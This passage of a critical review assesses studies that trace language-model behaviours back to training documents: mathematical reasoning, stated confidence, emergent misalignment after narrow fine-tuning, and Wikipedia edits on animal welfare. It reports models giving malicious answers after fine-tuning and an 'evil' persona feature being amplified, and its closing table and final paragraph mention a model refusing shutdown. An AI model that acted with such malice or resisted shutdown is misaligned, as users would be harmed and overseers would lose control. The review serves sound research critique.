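- Text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data, and other code about twice as common. Both were also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence.
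- Single documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the completion.

To test whether the correlation came from the similar wording of the queries, the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning queries but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, though some of the original correlation seemed to come from the way the model formats its steps. Together with the slope documents, this is good evidence that the scores reflect the type of problem as well as its wording.

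The absence of answers is weaker evidence, because the models were good at these tasks. After "7 − 4 =", a model that can subtract will give "3" a probability close to 1. As with very familiar facts, even the document from which it learned this answer would score close to zero. Most of the influence would be on less predictable parts of the solution, such as "First, let's evaluate". The factual questions were harder for the models, which probably left larger gradients for the answers. Comparing the reasoning queries with factual questions that the models answered equally well would show how much of the difference remains.

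The comparison of influence per document has a related weakness. Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the information in the completion, which is −ln(p) nats for a completion with probability p. Suppose a worked solution contains 20 nats and a factual answer 5, and a document raises the log-probability of each by 0.1. The document's score is 0.005 per nat for the solution and 0.02 for the fact. If the document helps with only one step, its effect is averaged over the whole solution, and the model will appear to rely less on single documents for reasoning than for facts.

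Ruis and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that the models might rely on documents so rare that a sample of this size contains hardly any, in which case the sampled documents could all be fairly unimportant. The researchers think this is unlikely because the top documents are clearly relevant and simple arithmetic is common. The formula for a slope is also unlikely to be rare, since millions of pupils learn it.

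The researchers also found that, in the larger model, the highest-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, even though one would expect facts to depend on fewer documents. They warn that this may be noise. For the reasoning query with the strongest effect, the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

Nobody has removed the slope documents and pretrained either model again, but Ruis and colleagues tested their method in fine-tuning, on tasks that included reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the examples with the highest influence lowered accuracy more than removing random examples or examples picked by plain gradient similarity. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They argue that a change in a model's parameters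 need not bring a corresponding change in its behaviour. A good result on one fine-tuning task is therefore limited evidence that a method ranks pretraining documents correctly for another task.

### Where a model learned to state its confidence

Language models can output a probability that their answers are correct, but this probability is often too high. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked whether this stated confidence comes from training text about the subject or from text about confidence in general. They had OLMo models answer questions and then give a probability that each answer was correct. For each case, they used BM25 to find ten documents similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply. They ran these searches separately on the pretraining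 and post-training data.

They scored each document by the similarity between its gradient and the gradient of the whole exchange. They then compared every content document with every confidence document:

ratio = pairs in which the content document scores higher / pairs in which the confidence document scores higher

| Model | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.80 |
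| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 1.11 | 1.22 |

A ratio of 0.75 means the content document won about 43% of the comparisons, and 1.12 means it won about 53%. Xia and colleagues conclude that the largest model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They also conclude that larger models don't base their confidence on content more than smaller ones do, but comparing one large model with two smaller ones can't establish an effect of size.

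It is doubtful whether the ratio measures the source of the stated confidence at all. The gradient covers the question, the answer and the request as well as the probability, which is only a few tokens long. When the researchers left the probability out, the largest model's ratio for pretraining documents changed from 0.75 to 0.74. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the score depends almost entirely on the rest of the exchange. They also used only the gradients of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. An embedding has no gradient in a text that doesn't contain its token, so the score depends on shared tokens, much as BM25 does.

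The pretraining documents may also have come from the wrong corpus. Xia and colleagues took them from the public WIMBD index of Dolma 1.7, which they list as the pretraining corpus of all three models. But the OLMo 2 pretraining mix consists almost entirely of documents from DCLM-Baseline, so the index probably covers a different corpus from the one used to train the two OLMo 2 models. The two collections may well share many web pages, but the index could return a document that the model never trained on. The post-training results don't have this problem, because the researchers built their own index of the published post-training data.

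### Villains in a stand-in corpus

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice, for example, may start giving malicious answers about unrelated subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of this behaviour in pretraining. They produced it in four open-weight models, which gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of test questions, depending on the model and the fine-tuning data.

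They used sparse autoencoders instead of an influence function. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. They compared the misaligned models with models they had fine-tuned on harmless advice, and picked features that were more active in the misaligned models and seemed related to misbehaviour. They then showed that such features affect behaviour by strengthening them one at a time in the harmless models. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, strengthening a feature that normally responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%.

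The link to training documents is much weaker. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents from Dolma 3 by how strongly they activated each of 23 such features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The makers of the four models don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders don't know whether the models trained on any of these documents. The researchers call their attribution correlational and say it identifies the kind of content that may have shaped the features.

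The result is partly circular even as a description of content. The researchers chose features whose labels mentioned topics such as jailbreaks and manipulation. People or language models write these labels by looking at texts that activate the feature, so other texts that activate it should fit the label. The sample also contained equal numbers of documents from each of 24 topics, so rare topics made up a larger share of it than of the real corpus.

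Vetter and colleagues then tested whether such documents could cause the behaviour. They fine-tuned three models on human-written documents converted into prompt-response pairs. The highest share of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a run where almost a third of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, the misaligned share reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced only 4.0% misaligned answers at the same learning rate, so the content of the retrieved documents mattered.

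This experiment adds documents to a finished model, so it can't show where the model first learned the features. The human-written text failed here, but it may still have taught the model about villains during pretraining, since fine-tuning may only connect an existing character to the assistant's role. Vetter and colleagues suggest this interpretation and say that the direct test would be to add or remove such documents earlier in training, which they didn't have the computing budget to do.

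### Wikipedia edits with known authors

Wikipedia keeps the history of every page, which shows exactly which words an editor added. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) used these histories to study a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, which had made 125 edits about animal welfare on 115 pages. Gnauck belongs to the group.

The researchers paired each of 36 sections that the group had edited with another section from the same article, such as one on a supermarket's history. They used TrackStar with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to rank all 72 sections for 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. The edited sections made up 68% of the top five for the welfare questions and 52% for the others, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because the edited sections ranked close to chance on the other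 questions, which served as a control, their high ranking on the welfare questions wasn't just due to being longer or better written.

But the experiment provides little evidence about the edits. One query was "Supermarket D animal welfare" (the paper replaces the real names), and half of the candidates were about animal welfare. BM25 would probably have separated the two halves at least as well, but the researchers don't report a comparison with it. They also didn't include welfare text by other writers, which they acknowledge they would need to separate the group's contribution from the topic in general. Nor do they give the dates of the edits. Without these, the edit history can't show that the new words existed when Meta collected Llama's training data, which is not public.

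In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 edited passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They used MAGIC to estimate the effect of removing each passage from training. They did this for five runs, which differed in the order of the passages. In every run, the ten most influential passages for the welfare questions were all edited ones. For the other questions, between four and six of the top ten were edited.

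Here the researchers know exactly what the fine-tuning data contained, and they checked the estimates against the effects of leaving out five subsets. The estimates put those effects in the correct order in every run. The researchers report a probability below 10⁻²³ that this was chance, but a random ordering of five subsets would be correct once in 120 times. Ten perfect results in a row are still strong evidence that MAGIC worked. The results also show, as most people would expect, that a model learns more about animal welfare from passages on the subject than from random ones.

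The researchers also compared two models, each fine-tuned on only one of the two sets. The model trained on the edits predicted welfare text much better, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) of 8.4, against 12.4 for the other model and 11.9 for the original model. The abstract describes this text as held out from training, but the methods section describes a test on the same two sets of passages.

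Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless claim that the edits have already changed how the leading commercial models treat animal welfare. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in those models than in their experiments. They based this estimate on the relative sizes of pretraining corpora, but MAGIC measured effects from fine-tuning, in which half of the training passages were edits. If the 118 passages average 500 tokens, they make up about four billionths of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Even if developers repeat Wikipedia nine times, as the estimate assumes, the share is about 35 billionths. The edits may have some effect on such models, but these experiments don't show how much.

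### How strong is each check?

| Behaviour | Candidates ranked | In the model's training data? | New training as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a shutdown | 10,000 chosen by shared words, or at least 10 million unfiltered | yes, part of the corpus | none |
| Mathematical reasoning | 5 million | yes, part of the corpus | separate fine-tuning tasks only |
| Stating confidence | 40 per answer, chosen by BM25 | doubtful for OLMo 2 pretraining, yes for post-training | none |
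| Emergent misalignment | 1 million | unknown | fine-tuning with documents added |
| Animal welfare, TrackStar | 72 | unknown | none |
| Animal welfare, MAGIC | 236 | yes, all of the fine-tuning data | fine-tuning with passages left out |

None of these studies ranked a whole pretraining corpus, or removed the top documents and pretrained the model again. The mathematics study provides the best evidence about pretraining, because its candidates came from the models' own data and its control queries rule out the simplest alternative explanation. But Cohere's corpus is private, so outsiders can't search the rest of it for the missing answers. The MAGIC experiment has the strongest causal check, but it provides the least evidence about pretraining.

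Retraining can confirm the source of a behaviour when the source has a recognisable form. For their own tests, Sindlinger and colleagues require a property that a filter can isolate and that particular training examples contain, rather than one that emerges only from a combination of examples.

Calculating slopes might meet both conditions. The formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) is commonly written in a limited number of ways in mathematics and code, so researchers could find most of them in a public corpus. They could train one small model without those pages and another without an equal number of other mathematics pages. If only the first model failed at slopes, they could test an influence ranking against a confirmed set of sources. The models would have to be large enough to learn the task, and the small ones in most retraining experiments may not be.

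The shutdown reply is harder to check by filtering the training data and retraining. A filter could remove stories about computers that plead for their lives, but the influential texts also included the one about the man in the desert. Deleting every text in which someone wants to go on living would remove a large part of fiction, and a model trained on the rest would differ from the original in far more than its replies about being switched off.
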